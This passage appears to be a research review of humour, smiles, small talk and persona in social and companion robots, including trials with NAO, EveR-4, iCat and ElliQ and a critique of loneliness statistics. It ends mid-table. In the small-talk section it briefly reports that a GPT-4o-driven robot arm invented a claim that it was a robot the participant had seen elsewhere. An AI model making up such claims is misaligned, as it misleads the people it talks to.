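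Of the people who heard these confessions, 47 per cent laughed, compared with 18 per cent of those who met the neutral robot. Most of the laughter followed the line about forgetting. The researchers had not planned the line as a joke, but it made light of a small embarrassment without mocking the person. Those who heard the confessions also looked at the robot for 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the neutral group.

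Ratings of engagement and of the robot's empathy did not differ significantly between the group with the confessing robot and the group with the neutral one. The confessing robot's empathy score was slightly higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a trial of that size would usually miss such a difference. Confessions may therefore still increase perceived empathy, as jokes did in the humour trial. The receptionist trial was less able to detect an effect because it compared different people who each gave a single rating, while the humour trial measured everyone before and after.

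For another group in the receptionist trial, NAO signalled attention without words by leaning forward about 20 degrees whenever the person spoke. These people looked at the robot for 79 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of them leaned towards it, compared with 18 per cent in the neutral group. They laughed no more than the neutral group did. Designers may therefore be able to hold people's attention without using humour.

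*Smiling and use of first-name by a healthcare receptionist robot* (Johanson and Ahn, 2020) tested the separate effects of two other signs of warmth. Forty students, with an average age of 24, each talked to the robot EveR-4 four times in about an hour, while a researcher behind the scenes chose its replies. In one conversation the robot smiled and used the student's first name, in one it did neither, and in the other two it did only one or the other.

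Smiling raised the average friendliness score from 61 to 69 on a scale from 20 to 100. Students also smiled back more, and they rated the smiling robot as more humanlike and more capable of thinking and feeling. They did not find it more humorous, which suggests that people can tell a warm robot from a funny one. The average friendliness score was 65 whether or not the robot used the first name. Using the name did make students more likely to call the robot "humane", but that was one result among 18 pairs of words, and about one would be expected by chance.

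Because every student saw all four versions within an hour, many could probably guess what the researchers were varying and may have answered accordingly. Some students called EveR-4 "scary" or "creepy", so a smile might have a different effect on a robot with a less realistic face.

In the group's last trial, Johanson and colleagues showed 100 people videos of a robot nurse with a tired, worried patient. In some versions the robot made sympathetic remarks, such as "That sounds really hard," and in some it nodded. The remarks raised viewers' ratings of the robot's empathy, their trust in it and their satisfaction, and lowered their distrust. Nodding had no significant effect, possibly because it was too slight to notice on video.

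These viewers judged how a robot treated someone else, and they might feel differently in the patient's place. Still, this trial measured trust and the humour trial did not, so designers who cite the Auckland work as evidence that a persona builds trust are relying on the robot's sympathetic remarks, not its jokes.

### Small talk during a shared task

A robot can build rapport without a face or a prepared joke. In *See You Later, Alligator*, Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025) used an industrial robot arm that handed people plastic pipes to assemble. The 58 participants had an average age of 25. The arm confirmed each request for everyone, and for half of them it also made small talk, which GPT-4o generated partly from an interest the person had named beforehand, such as music or travel.

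All 29 people in the small-talk group answered the robot arm, and 17 asked it questions of their own. After it delivered the last pipe, 19 kept talking to it. One ended with "See you later, alligator", and the robot replied, "In a while, crocodile."

The small-talk group reported much higher rapport, by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the average person in that group felt more rapport than about 99 per cent of the other group. This does not show that small talk works four times as well as jokes, because EveR-4 held a proper conversation in both of its versions, whereas the quiet arm gave people almost nothing to have rapport with. The comparison tests the effect of conversation in general and cannot separate friendliness from personal interest or from the amount of talk.

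Despite the rapport, small talk had no significant effect on how bored people felt or on whether they wanted to work with the robot again. The task took longer because people stopped to talk. Facial analysis software detected more joy in the small-talk group, but also more contempt.

Several people disliked how often the robot asked questions, and some felt obliged to answer. One felt bad about stopping it even though the task was over. The robot also made things up. When a participant asked whether it was the robot they passed in a nearby building, it replied, "Yes, that's likely me," although it had no way of knowing. The experiment had no older participants, so it cannot show whether older people would feel more or less pressure to keep talking. Pineda and colleagues also excluded five people because the software had trouble with their accents, which removed some of the people most likely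 to have had a frustrating conversation.

### Whole personalities

Most companies sell a complete character that combines jokes, smiles and small talk. A University of Chicago team studied complete robot characters in 2025. *Supplemental Document for Exploring the Benefits of Different Robot Personalities*, by Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues, describes three characters for a NAO robot that led people through well-being exercises, such as naming three good things in their lives. The baseline character was efficient and polite but "not the warmest in demeanor", the second was highly extraverted, and the third was prone to worry.

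The team gave GPT-4o a list of traits and a backstory for each character. They instructed the extravert to be talkative, warm and assertive, and the worrier to speak less formally and struggle to speak fluently. People in Auckland had responded well when NAO said it was nervous, so an anxious character may be a less odd choice for a well-being coach than it seems. After the exercises, participants answered the questionnaire about their enjoyment, emotional state and readiness to change.

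The supplement describes the design but contains no results. The design limits what any result could show about humour, because the team listed wit under imagination, a trait on which the three characters did not differ. The extravert was also warmer, more talkative and more assertive than the baseline, so if people preferred it, the experiment could not show which of these traits they liked.

It is also unclear whether people see personality in machines in terms of the same traits as in one another. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conversational agents with 395 people. An agent's personality affected how satisfied people were and whether they wanted to keep using it. Agreeableness partly emerged from their ratings as a separate trait, but extraversion did not. Designers may get more reliable results by specifying particular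 habits, such as how often the robot starts a conversation, than by asking a language model to act extraverted.

### The style and setting of a joke

*Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability* (Velentza and Bosser, 2026) compared different kinds of joke, which none of the experiments above did. A small humanoid called Navel told 16 engineering students aged 23 to 25 eight jokes that GPT-4 had written and the researchers had selected. The students judged aggressive jokes funny 61 per cent of the time, affiliative ones 48 per cent and self-defeating ones 39 per cent.

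Giving a care robot more insults and fewer jokes about itself because of these results would probably be a mistake. The students knew one another, and the people in the personal jokes had agreed beforehand that the incidents could be used. An older person teased by a robot at home has made no such agreement, and older people may enjoy such humour less than students do. There were also only two jokes in each style, so one good or bad joke could have changed the ranking.

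People do not seem to rate a joke lower just because it comes from a machine. In *A funny companion*, participants rated humorous lines well above ordinary ones, and the gap was at least as large when they believed the source was an AI (1.9 points) as when they believed it was a person (1.6 points).

Jokes can also help a robot make an unwelcome request, if someone chooses them carefully. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* (Ushijima, Satake and Kanda, 2024) describes a security robot meant to talk people out of jumping a queue. The researchers paid 100 professional writers for 500 humorous phrases, then asked other people to imagine being the queue-jumper and rate how effective and how uncomfortable each phrase was. They used these ratings to train a program to pick the best phrase for a given situation. In a video experiment, the program's choices discouraged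 queue-jumping more than standard requests did. This tests whether humour changes behaviour more directly than the EveR-4 trial did, although participants only reported what they would do. The result applies to phrases selected as the best of 500, and discomfort was one of the main factors the program was trained to predict.

### Jokes after a mistake

Companion robots mishear, interrupt and repeat themselves, so designers have to decide what the robot should say afterwards. Earlier experiments suggest that a joke can help. Ushijima and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people judged a service robot more favourably if it responded to a failure with humour rather than a standard response, provided that the failure was not severe. In another, by Green and colleagues, a failed task lowered the robot's perceived warmth and competence less when the robot used humour.

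Some of this benefit may come simply from the robot speaking. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) reports three studies of robots that made errors. People found a robot that spoke after its error funnier and more relatable than one that did not, and swearing tended to work best. Speaking also made it clearer that something had gone wrong. The paper recommends trying robots that swear in places such as college campuses, but few designers would try them in a care home without first asking the residents.

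Experiments should also compare joking about a robot's mistake with a good apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that earlier research found a specific explanation restores trust better than a vague acknowledgement, and that adding an apology helps further. Unlike a joke about the robot's ears, "Sorry, the television was on and I misheard you" tells the owner what to do next time.

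Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, have designed an experiment to compare plain and humorous apologies from a robot. They plan to recruit 160 people online to sort boxes with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot will either deliver a box late, which lowers the person's score slightly, or fetch the wrong box, which lowers it more. It will then give one of the two apologies. The team expects humour to restore more trust after the small error, and expects this advantage to shrink or reverse after the large one, when a joke may seem to make light of the problem.

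The experiment has no results yet. Even its severe error only makes participants lose points, which is much less serious than a companion robot reminding its owner to take the wrong tablet.

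## Experiments with older adults

The largest experiment described here on humour and older people found no benefit, although companies sell joking robots to people in their seventies and eighties. Li and Seaborn recruited 249 Japanese adults aged 65 to 80 through a crowdsourcing website and showed each one video of an animated character called Mikan. The character, which looks like a woman in formal dress, gave its name and described its functions and interests. Three-quarters of the viewers were men, and 96 per cent had never used an animated character of this kind.

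### A joke in a first greeting

The researchers made three versions of the video. In the laughing version, Mikan asked why the computer was feeling cold, then laughed and blamed the open Windows. The smiling and neutral versions left out that joke. All three contained a pun on Mikan's name, which is Japanese for mandarin orange: "Although I'm not an edible 'Mikan,' I absolutely love oranges!"

Average acceptance was 2.9 out of 5 for the laughing version of Mikan and 2.8 for each of the other two (p = 0.420). The researchers also asked people to help train Mikan by writing an imaginary conversation with it. In the laughing group, 71 per cent agreed, compared with 72 per cent in each of the others, and all three groups wrote similar amounts.

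People's general attitudes mattered more. Those who were more positive about technology, or about intelligent agents in particular, accepted Mikan more readily. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.45, so each attitude accounted for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance. Some of this relationship may reflect a habit of agreeing with statements, because people answered the attitude and acceptance questions in one sitting on the same five-point scale.

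With groups of this size, the experiment had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference between the laughing and neutral versions (a quarter of a point, or 0.4 standard deviations). The three jokes told by the robot nurse EveR-4 raised its likability among students and staff by about 0.6. An effect of that size on acceptance would probably have shown up in this experiment, but a small one could easily have been missed.

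However, even the neutral version included the pun, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second joke and a laugh. If one light remark is enough to make a character seem friendly, the neutral version already had most of the benefit.

The second joke may also have failed to amuse viewers. It came from an English-language list of technology jokes and depends on the word "windows", but the ordinary Japanese word for a window is *mado*. The researchers had eight members of their laboratory check the facial expressions but did not ask the older viewers whether they found Mikan funny. The result could therefore mean either that humour does not affect acceptance or that this joke did not amuse people.

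The measure of acceptance could also have hidden an effect. It combined 26 questions about topics including enjoyment, usability and privacy. A joke might make a character more enjoyable without easing privacy worries, and an overall average would dilute the gain. Li and Seaborn did not measure rapport, which would have been difficult because participants could not reply to Mikan. The request for help cannot serve as a measure of rapport because it came from the researchers, who were paying the participants.

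The result suggests that adding a joke to a robot's first greeting is unlikely to have much effect. It is much weaker evidence about a robot that jokes in conversation with someone who already knows it.

### Faces and turn-taking

A robot's face affected older people's ratings in an experiment in Taiwan, although Mikan's smile did no better than its neutral expression. For *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport*, Yueh, Lin and Lin (2026) had 53 people aged 65 to 85, most of them women, play a game with two Kebbi robots, which are 35 centimetres tall and have a screen for a face. In the game, Radish Squat, each player performs an action, such as nodding or flapping imaginary wings, and then names the player who goes next.

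The game lasted 30 turns, or about 12 minutes. An "inclusive" robot chose the person on 75 per cent of its turns. An "exclusive" robot did so on only 25 per cent and otherwise chose the other robot. For 27 people, the inclusive robot looked happy and the exclusive one unhappy. For the remaining 26, the researchers swapped the faces. Each person then rated both robots on a nine-question rapport scale, with these average scores out of 5:

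| Robot's behaviour | Happy face | Unhappy face |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Exclusive | 4.44 | 3.77 |

The exclusive robots averaged about 4.1 for rapport and the inclusive ones about 3.8, although the abstract concludes that inclusive behaviour improved rapport. The happy, exclusive robot was also the most trusted, scoring 5.13 out of 6, while the other three combinations scored between 4.48 and 4.66.

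Yueh and colleagues suggest that people being left out look to a robot's face for clues about its intentions, so a smile matters more to them. Their design cannot establish this, because each person met only two of the four combinations. One group gave the scores of 4.44 and 3.88, and another gave the 3.74 and 3.77. The people who met the happy, exclusive robot may have been more generous raters. Before the game, they scored slightly higher than the other group on a questionnaire about accepting robots (36.1 against 34.0 out of 40).

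The evidence for the happy face is somewhat better, since everyone rated one happy robot and one unhappy robot. The happy robots scored higher on average for rapport (4.08 against 3.82) and acceptance (4.45 against 4.12). But the unhappy face had furrowed brows, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip, which sounds more like disgust than sadness. Neither robot in the main game had a neutral face, so the experiment may have measured the harm done by a scowl more than the benefit of a smile. That would explain why smiling made no difference to Mikan. Avoiding a hostile expression is probably more important for a designer than making a robot look constantly cheerful.

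### Gentle humour in health stories

The Taiwanese robots told no jokes, but Quan and colleagues tested humour in written stories about changing a health habit. They recruited 31 people aged 61 to 82 in an American college town, 25 of them women, and gave each person four stories of 300 to 375 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote the stories, but the researchers presented them as posts by older people in online communities.

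Two of the stories were the same for everyone. The model wrote the other two about a habit the reader had found hard to start or keep up, and based each plot on a small strategy for dealing with it. One story in each pair was humorous.

The prompts asked for gentle jokes about everyday routines and the narrator's own failings, with a mild mismatch between what the narrator intended and what happened. For example, the narrator might buy walking shoes and then wear them mainly to the fridge. Each story had to begin with a wry remark at the narrator's own expense and end with a small success. The prompts banned sarcasm, irony, ridicule, teasing, hidden punch lines, heavy slang and culture-specific references.

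Personalisation worked better than humour. It raised ratings of a story's relevance by 0.58 points and its relatability by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, although the second result was less certain. Of the 31 people, 26 chose a personalised story as the most relevant of the four. One reader said it was "like someone was looking at my brain at my problems".

Humour had no significant effect on empathy with the narrator or on how understandable, relatable, relevant or authentic people found the stories. All five estimates were slightly negative. Among the personalised stories, the humorous ones averaged a little lower on every measure. This may be chance, but there is no sign that humour improved the personalised stories.

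Twelve other people rated how funny and light-hearted all the stories were, and the humorous ones did score about two points higher on a ten-point scale. One reader called a humorous story "fun to read" but felt most empathy with the narrator of a serious story, whose situation was more familiar. Another said that humour made a narrator more likeable. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because EveR-4's jokes had one of their clearer effects on liking, which the researchers in the story experiment did not ask everyone to rate.

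Readers' ratings also left little room for improvement, since more than half were at the maximum of seven. The sample was unusually fond of humour, rating their enjoyment of light, humorous stories at 6.3 out of 7 on average. Nobody gave a rating below 5, so the experiment included no one who dislikes jokes. Even so, one reader who liked humour thought some of the stories were "trying to be funny and clever", and another grew tired of the style after the first story.

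Of the two stories that everyone read, "Jack" told the serious one and "Mary" the humorous one, so a reader's preference for Mary could have come from her jokes, her sex or anything else that differed between the stories. The personalised pairs could differ in narrator, topic and strategy. Having the same narrator tell each story with and without jokes would have better isolated the effect of humour.

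A robot could not use these stories unchanged, because their humour depends on the narrator having struggled with the same habit as the reader, and a robot has no experience of trying to eat less. It would have to tell the story about somebody else or pretend that the experience was its own.

### More and less sociable robots

Experiments with the iCat, a robot made by Philips, compared how older people responded to warmer and cooler manners in the robot. The iCat is 38 centimetres tall and cannot move around, but its lips, eyes and eyebrows move. *The influence of social presence on acceptance of a companion robot* (Heerink, Kröse and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 40 people aged 65 and over each talked to one of two versions for about five minutes while a hidden operator controlled it. They asked it to do simple tasks, such as setting an alarm and giving the weather forecast.

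Both versions used nearly the same words. The more sociable one looked at the person rather than past them, smiled, nodded, used their name and spoke with a livelier voice. It waited for the person to finish speaking and apologised for mistakes, such as saying good morning in the afternoon.

People who met the more sociable iCat enjoyed it more and had a stronger sense of being with someone. They were also more inclined to use it in the next few days, by about 0.7 standard deviations. They did not find it significantly more useful or easier to use. The significant results had p values from 0.029 to 0.048, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the six outcomes tested. Still, this experiment provides better evidence than the Mikan experiment that a character's manner can affect acceptance among older people, because here the participants talked to the robot.

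Heerink, Kröse and colleagues (2010), in *Relating conversational expressiveness to social presence and acceptance*, then used video to study how people behaved. They present this as a new experiment, but its results for intention to use and sense of company match the 2008 figures to three decimal places. The results almost certainly come from the same 40 people, so they should not count as a second success.

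Observers who did not know about the two versions scored each person's smiles, nods, laughs and other expressions. People were more expressive overall with the sociable robot, although no single expression differed significantly. Overall expressiveness was barely correlated with wanting to use the robot (0.09). People who frowned, shook their heads, moved away or showed other negative expressions more often tended to be less willing to use it (−0.36). Designers who test jokes on older people should therefore look for negative reactions as well as laughter.

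Older people's intentions to use a robot did predict their use of it over a few days. In a separate experiment in the 2008 paper, 30 older people tried an iCat that offered weather forecasts, television listings and jokes from a touch screen. Heerink and colleagues then left the robot in a tea room. People who had said they would use it spent more time with it (a correlation of 0.63), as did those who thought it was easy to use (0.66). Those who found it a more pleasant conversational partner spent only slightly more time with it (0.21), a correlation that could have been due to chance.

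In *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) had 23 people aged 60 to 80 play a game with two robots, one of which kept making mistakes that the other corrected. Participants trusted the accurate robot more and were more willing to use it, yet many preferred whichever robot looked more appealing or made mistakes that seemed human. A fallible, endearing persona may therefore make people like a robot without making them trust it enough for tasks such as medication reminders.

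### A robot compared with a person

In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, a team from Heidelberg and Karlsruhe examined whether older people respond to a robot as they do to a human stranger. Thirty-five people with an average age of 78 each had one conversation with a person and one with the small humanoid Navel. An operator in another room selected the robot's scripted lines. During each conversation, an experimenter prompted some participants to talk about the good qualities of their families, but this made no significant difference.

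Software that reads facial expressions found similar amounts of happiness with both partners. It detected a happy face at the start of 21 conversations with the robot and 22 with the human. Heart rates did not differ significantly either. The paper interprets slightly lower heart rates with the robot as a sign that people were more relaxed, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the two partners had the same effect, especially in a sample of 35.

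When the team checked the videos, they found that the facial software often labelled people as sad or disgusted while they were concentrating on a question. A robot that used such software to judge whether a joke had worked might mistake an effort to follow the joke for dislike.

In the questionnaire, 33 of the 35 people found the robot friendly, but few wanted to touch it or have its attention. Its childlike appearance clashed with its serious questions, such as those about life satisfaction. Some people called it cute, while one compared the conversation to calling a hotline. Everyone met the same robot character, so the experiment cannot show whether more warmth or humour would have helped. The results suggest that a cute persona may be a poor choice for a robot that asks adults about their lives.

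### Why the results may differ from those in students

None of the experiments described so far has directly tested whether robot humour works on younger people but not older ones, because none gave the same jokes to both age groups.

Experiments with the iCat robot are among the closest comparisons, although they tested sociability and not humour. Boris de Ruyter and colleagues found that younger adults accepted an extravert iCat more readily than an introvert one. Heerink and colleagues repeated that experiment with older people and could not confirm the effect on acceptance. But when they used a revised questionnaire in 2008, older people did prefer the sociable version. Another account of the iCat research, *Measuring the influence of social abilities on acceptance of an interface robot*, reports that older people in care institutions felt more comfortable and were more expressive with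 the sociable robot. The first result therefore probably had more to do with what the team measured than with older people being unable to enjoy a warm robot.

University students who played an earlier version of the Taiwanese game chose the inclusive robot more often, whereas the older players chose the exclusive one more often, by an average of 6.4 times to 5.3. Several older players explained that they wanted everyone to have a turn, and choosing the exclusive robot evened things out because its partner gave it few turns. The difference between the groups could reflect generation, sex or how each group understood the game, as well as age. It also does not show whether older people find robots less funny.

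Differences in what researchers measured may explain more of the gap, since liking and acceptance do not always go together. EveR-4's jokes raised likability and sociability, whereas Li and Seaborn measured acceptance and Quan and colleagues measured empathy and relevance. The iCat videos partly support this explanation, because people's expressiveness did not predict whether they wanted to use the robot. But none of these experiments varied humour and measured both liking and acceptance in the same older people.

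Another difference is that the students spoke with EveR-4 in person, while the older people watched a video or read a story. Quan and colleagues cite a ten-day trial in which a humorous chatbot increased physical activity among younger adults by keeping them engaged. Older people might also benefit from humour over repeated conversations, but an experiment with a single video cannot show this.

A robot body does not guarantee a better reception. *Voice Over Body?* (Seaborn, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2023) compared two forms of the same AI facilitator, a small humanoid and a voice from a speaker, in group conversations among 36 older adults. Talkative participants had a worse experience with the humanoid. This may not apply to companions, because the facilitator also had to stop people who talked too much, but it gives reason to doubt that Mikan would have succeeded as a robot.

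Researchers have also compared responses among older people. Li and Seaborn found that acceptance of Mikan was not significantly higher among people who already knew about animated characters (average 3.0) than among those who did not (2.8). In the health stories, neither age nor a stronger liking for humour significantly changed the effect of the jokes. These tests were weak because only about a quarter of Mikan's viewers were familiar with such characters and nearly all the story readers loved humour.

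Other explanations remain untested. Li and Seaborn suggest that culture, personality, the choice of joke or the way older people approach humour could account for their result. Sex is another possible explanation, since about 80 per cent of EveR-4's participants were women, compared with 24 per cent of Mikan's viewers. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would need to have younger and older people talk to the same robot, with and without jokes that both groups had already found funny, and measure liking, rapport and acceptance separately.

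## Companion robots in private homes: usage records, surveys and field trials

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, whereas some older Americans have lived with ElliQ for years. If people tire of a warm, joking persona, it should show among these long-term users. But the evidence from their homes consists mainly of usage counts and satisfaction surveys, most of it from the company that makes the robot or the agencies that give it away.

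### From test homes to Medicaid

Intuition Robotics unveiled ElliQ at London's Design Museum in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 it tested the robot with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in California and Florida. According to the company, most participants in its test programme had little experience of technology and scored high on a loneliness scale before they joined. Broadbent and colleagues report that many of those who kept the robot for at least six months considered it a friend. The company did not publish the results academically, but used them to adjust how often the robot speaks first and what it offers.

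The company began selling ElliQ in 2022, and the New York State Office for the Aging started giving it to isolated older people the same year. Robotics 24/7 reports that more than 800 New Yorkers received one in about a year. Other agencies followed, and Saslow puts the number shipped across the United States since 2023 at a few thousand. Most users got the robot free. Anyone who leases it privately pays $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*.

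In March 2026 Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pay for ElliQ. Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply the robot only to selected groups, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that Washington set no cap on numbers and acted after a pilot in two coastal counties. Skuler argues that one extra year of independent living would make the robot worth its cost. The pilot's reported results cover loneliness, ease of use and activity, but not how long people stayed in their own homes.

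The main figures for ElliQ come from these sources:

| Result | Sample | Measure | Response rate | Who collected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: 33.6 interactions a day (Fortune) | Programme participants, number not given | The robots' usage records | Not applicable | The company's robots; the state agency reported it |
| New York: 95% less lonely (Broadbent and colleagues) | 107 people who had the robot for at least 30 days | Users' own reports | Not given | The state programme, with the company |
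| Washington: 60 interactions a day, 95% less lonely (Fierce Healthcare) | Not given | Usage records and users' own reports | Not given | The pilot programme, with the company |
| Several programmes: 80% less lonely with the robot there (Broadbent and colleagues) | 173 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days | CoBot-I-7 questionnaire | 62% | Mainly the company |
| Company survey: humour fourth of six behaviours | 40 volunteers | Ranking, online or by phone | Not given | The company |

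None of these results has a comparison group, so none can show how the same people would have felt without the robot.

### Interactions per day

Skuler told investors in January 2026 that people interacted with their robots an average of 41 times a day, which falls between the New York and Washington figures. The company has not given a definition of an interaction with these numbers. By Skuler's own estimate, the robot starts about 60 per cent of them, so New York's 33.6 a day might include 20 started by the robot and 13 by the person. If the robot offers a game and its owner answers "Not now", that could count as an interaction. The higher figures may mean that people enjoy newer versions more, that the robot speaks up more often, or that the company changed how it counts.

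Participants in the Washington pilot averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, or about five a week together. At 60 interactions a day, they did roughly one such activity for every 80 interactions. Yet Robotics 24/7 reports that more than 75 per cent of interactions in New York related to improving users' social, physical and mental well-being. Unless New Yorkers used the robot very differently, that category must include a good deal of ordinary chat.

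The counts suggest that many people leave the robot switched on and answer it, even though it interrupts them. But averages can hide wide variation. In Broadbent and colleagues' sample, one person used the robot on only 18 per cent of the days since registering, while others used it every day.

People may not need to interact with a robot often to become less lonely. In a Japanese trial of the small talking robot BOCCO emo, people became less lonely while exchanging messages with it only 5.5 times a day on average.

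### The 95 per cent reduction in loneliness

Robotics 24/7 wrote that the New York pilot "effectively reduced loneliness by 95%", and Broadbent and colleagues also call it a 95 per cent reduction. Greg Olsen, the head of the state agency, told Fortune that 95 per cent of users reported a reduction, which is quite a different claim.

Olsen's version is almost certainly correct. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, the usual research measure, runs from 20 to 80, so even a fall from the loneliest possible score to the least lonely would be a drop of only 75 per cent. Olsen's version does not distinguish people who feel slightly less lonely from those who feel much less lonely.

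The 95 per cent figure represents about 102 of the 107 people sampled. Everyone in the sample had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so the figure excludes anyone who sent it back in the first month. Some of the 107 were also in Broadbent and colleagues' sample of 173, so the two results partly reflect the same people's answers.

These users had also agreed to take a robot, which many people would not. Robillard, Kaye and colleagues surveyed 825 members of an Oregon research panel, whose average age was 64, and most did not expect a companion robot to make them less lonely. People who accept one are probably more hopeful about it, and they may report a benefit because they expected one. If the benefit is real, their greater hopefulness matters little to an agency that gives robots only to volunteers.

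Washington's results depend heavily on the question. Although 95 per cent of participants reported reduced loneliness, only 43 per cent noted feeling safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot's presence and its links to family, friends and services. The lower figure may count only people who mentioned all three feelings. The number of participants is also unknown. Saslow describes the scheme that gave Jan Worrell her robot, which was probably this one, as a pilot for a few dozen people. If there were 40 participants, the 5 per cent who did not report reduced loneliness would be two people.

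### Broadbent's survey and the CoBot-I-7

The most informative survey of ElliQ users is Broadbent and colleagues' 2024 study. Skuler is a co-author. The lead author, University of Auckland psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent, said that Intuition Robotics had primarily run the study (Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*). The article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none, and Broadbent told Demaitre that a randomised trial would be the next step.

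The company approached 278 users. The 173 who replied had registered, on average, more than nine months earlier. Eighty per cent agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 74 per cent said their quality of life was better or very much better since getting it. Only 56 per cent agreed that it helped them connect with other people.

The people who replied had used the robot on more days than those who did not, a difference acknowledged in the paper. About 138 of the 173 who replied (80 per cent) said they felt less lonely. Assuming their answers were accurate, the share among all 278 users approached would be 50 per cent if none of the 105 who did not reply felt less lonely, and 87 per cent if all of them did. The real figure is probably well above the lower limit, since even the less active users showed a degree of engagement described in the paper as relatively good.

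The answers came from a new questionnaire, the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I-7). Its seven short questions cover loneliness, health, cognition, mood and quality of life. According to ScienceBlog, Broadbent and two of her co-authors on the ElliQ paper, Murali Doraiswamy and Samantha Boardman, developed it to be easier for older people than existing scales.

ElliQ presents the questionnaire itself. This is convenient, but a robot with a friendly persona is then asking its owner whether it has been good company. Some owners may answer out of politeness, as the students in the 1994 computer experiment seemed to, although that result is in doubt. A researcher could avoid this problem by asking the questions over the phone.

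The wording of the loneliness question is a bigger problem. It requires people to judge the robot's effect on them, which is hard to do accurately after nine months in which much else may have changed. The UCLA scale measures how often a person has certain feelings and does not mention a robot, so researchers can compare scores from before and after one arrives. In *Measuring the Efficacy of ElliQ*, the company notes that it could give both questionnaires repeatedly to track changes. Broadbent and colleagues report no scores from before the robot arrived.

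### Where humour ranked

Only the company's own survey asked specifically about humour. For Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022), 40 users who had lived with the robot for an average of 221 days ranked the behaviours that gave them a sense of companionship:

1. Asking about them or their well-being
2. Greeting them or saying goodbye or goodnight
3. Responding with empathy
4. Saying something cute or funny
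5. Offering to do activities with them
6. Listening when they need to talk

The three behaviours ranked above humour are all forms of warmth or courtesy, which fits the laboratory finding that people distinguish a warm robot from a funny one. The survey is only weak support for advising designers to write better greetings before more jokes, though that advice is probably good. The company published only the order, so humour might have been a close fourth or a very distant one. It also combined "cute" with "funny", although a robot can be cute without joking, for example when it bows.

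Listening ranked surprisingly low, given how many people say they confide in ElliQ. But the survey took place more than a year before the company added generative AI, when the robot was probably poor at listening. Users might rank both listening and humour differently today.

Jokes may also have effects other than companionship. A person could find the robot's jokes unimportant to their sense of company but still tolerate its reminders more readily because of them, a possibility the survey did not cover.

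### Jan Worrell and other users

Saslow's portrait of Worrell adds individual detail that the averages leave out. Firefighters brought the robot to her house in 2023, and one told Worrell she would love "her". "It," Worrell corrected him. "Not her." Her nearest relative lived more than 100 miles away and she sometimes went days without seeing anyone, but she insisted she was doing fine on her own.

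The robot first told her a mild joke, saying it had worried about being delivered to the wrong house. The joke did not persuade her to talk, and she agreed only after the robot had asked repeatedly.

Years later, she calls the robot "she". She tells her yoga class that it dances, plays games, tells jokes and checks on her. She worries that she must be simple-minded to care so much about a robot, then decides that she doesn't mind. When she gets home, it asks how her day was, and she has a lot to tell it. She enjoys the jokes, but in the scenes Saslow describes, having someone to come home to seems to be a bigger reason she keeps using the robot.

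The robot's limits are mostly physical. It can't help Worrell, who is 4 feet 6 inches tall and has scoliosis, carry her groceries up 12 stairs. It also stopped working when a storm cut off her electricity, which is when a woman living alone might have needed it most.

The story also shows why a survey could mislead. Worrell had done yoga with the same six women for a decade, but they had begun to stay afterwards and talk only in the last few months. If she now told a researcher that she felt less lonely than in 2023, the reason could be the robot, the new friendships or both. ElliQ might even have made her more sociable, but it is impossible to tell from one case.

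Other users' accounts are also mixed. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in Maryland with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, told AARP that the robot remembers her cat's name and that she has exercised more often since it arrived. Not all the users studied by Broadbent and colleagues welcomed its prompts, and the researchers concluded that it best suits people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites complaints about unprompted conversation from other studies, including that the robot talked a lot and threatened people's independence.

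People who dislike a robot may return it before anyone surveys them. Lee, Yun and Park avoided this problem in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* by comparing people who kept a Hyodol doll with people who returned it. A similar comparison in ElliQ's programmes would probably show more about which jokes and interruptions put people off.

### Controlled trials

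Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the registry entry for a randomised trial of ElliQ (NCT03972787), which began in March 2019 in Toronto and San Francisco. Participants were aged 70 and over, lived alone and used little technology. Half were to receive the robot for eight weeks while the others waited, and the waiting group would then receive it. The main outcome was loneliness, measured on the 20-question UCLA scale at the start and in weeks 9 and 18.

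The researchers planned to recruit 100 people and enrolled 54. The registry lists the trial as completed but shows no results, and they do not appear to have been published in a journal. There also appear to be no published results from any other controlled trial of ElliQ. Results sometimes go unpublished because a trial found no effect, but the shortfall in recruitment or the pandemic, which began a year after the trial did, could equally explain their absence here. Even a null result would be fairly weak evidence about today's robot, which has a new voice and uses a language model.

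The best published trial of a talking robot in private homes is a Japanese study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone to spend four weeks with the robot BOCCO emo or without a robot. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

| Outcome | Robot group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference between the changes |
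|---|---|---|---|
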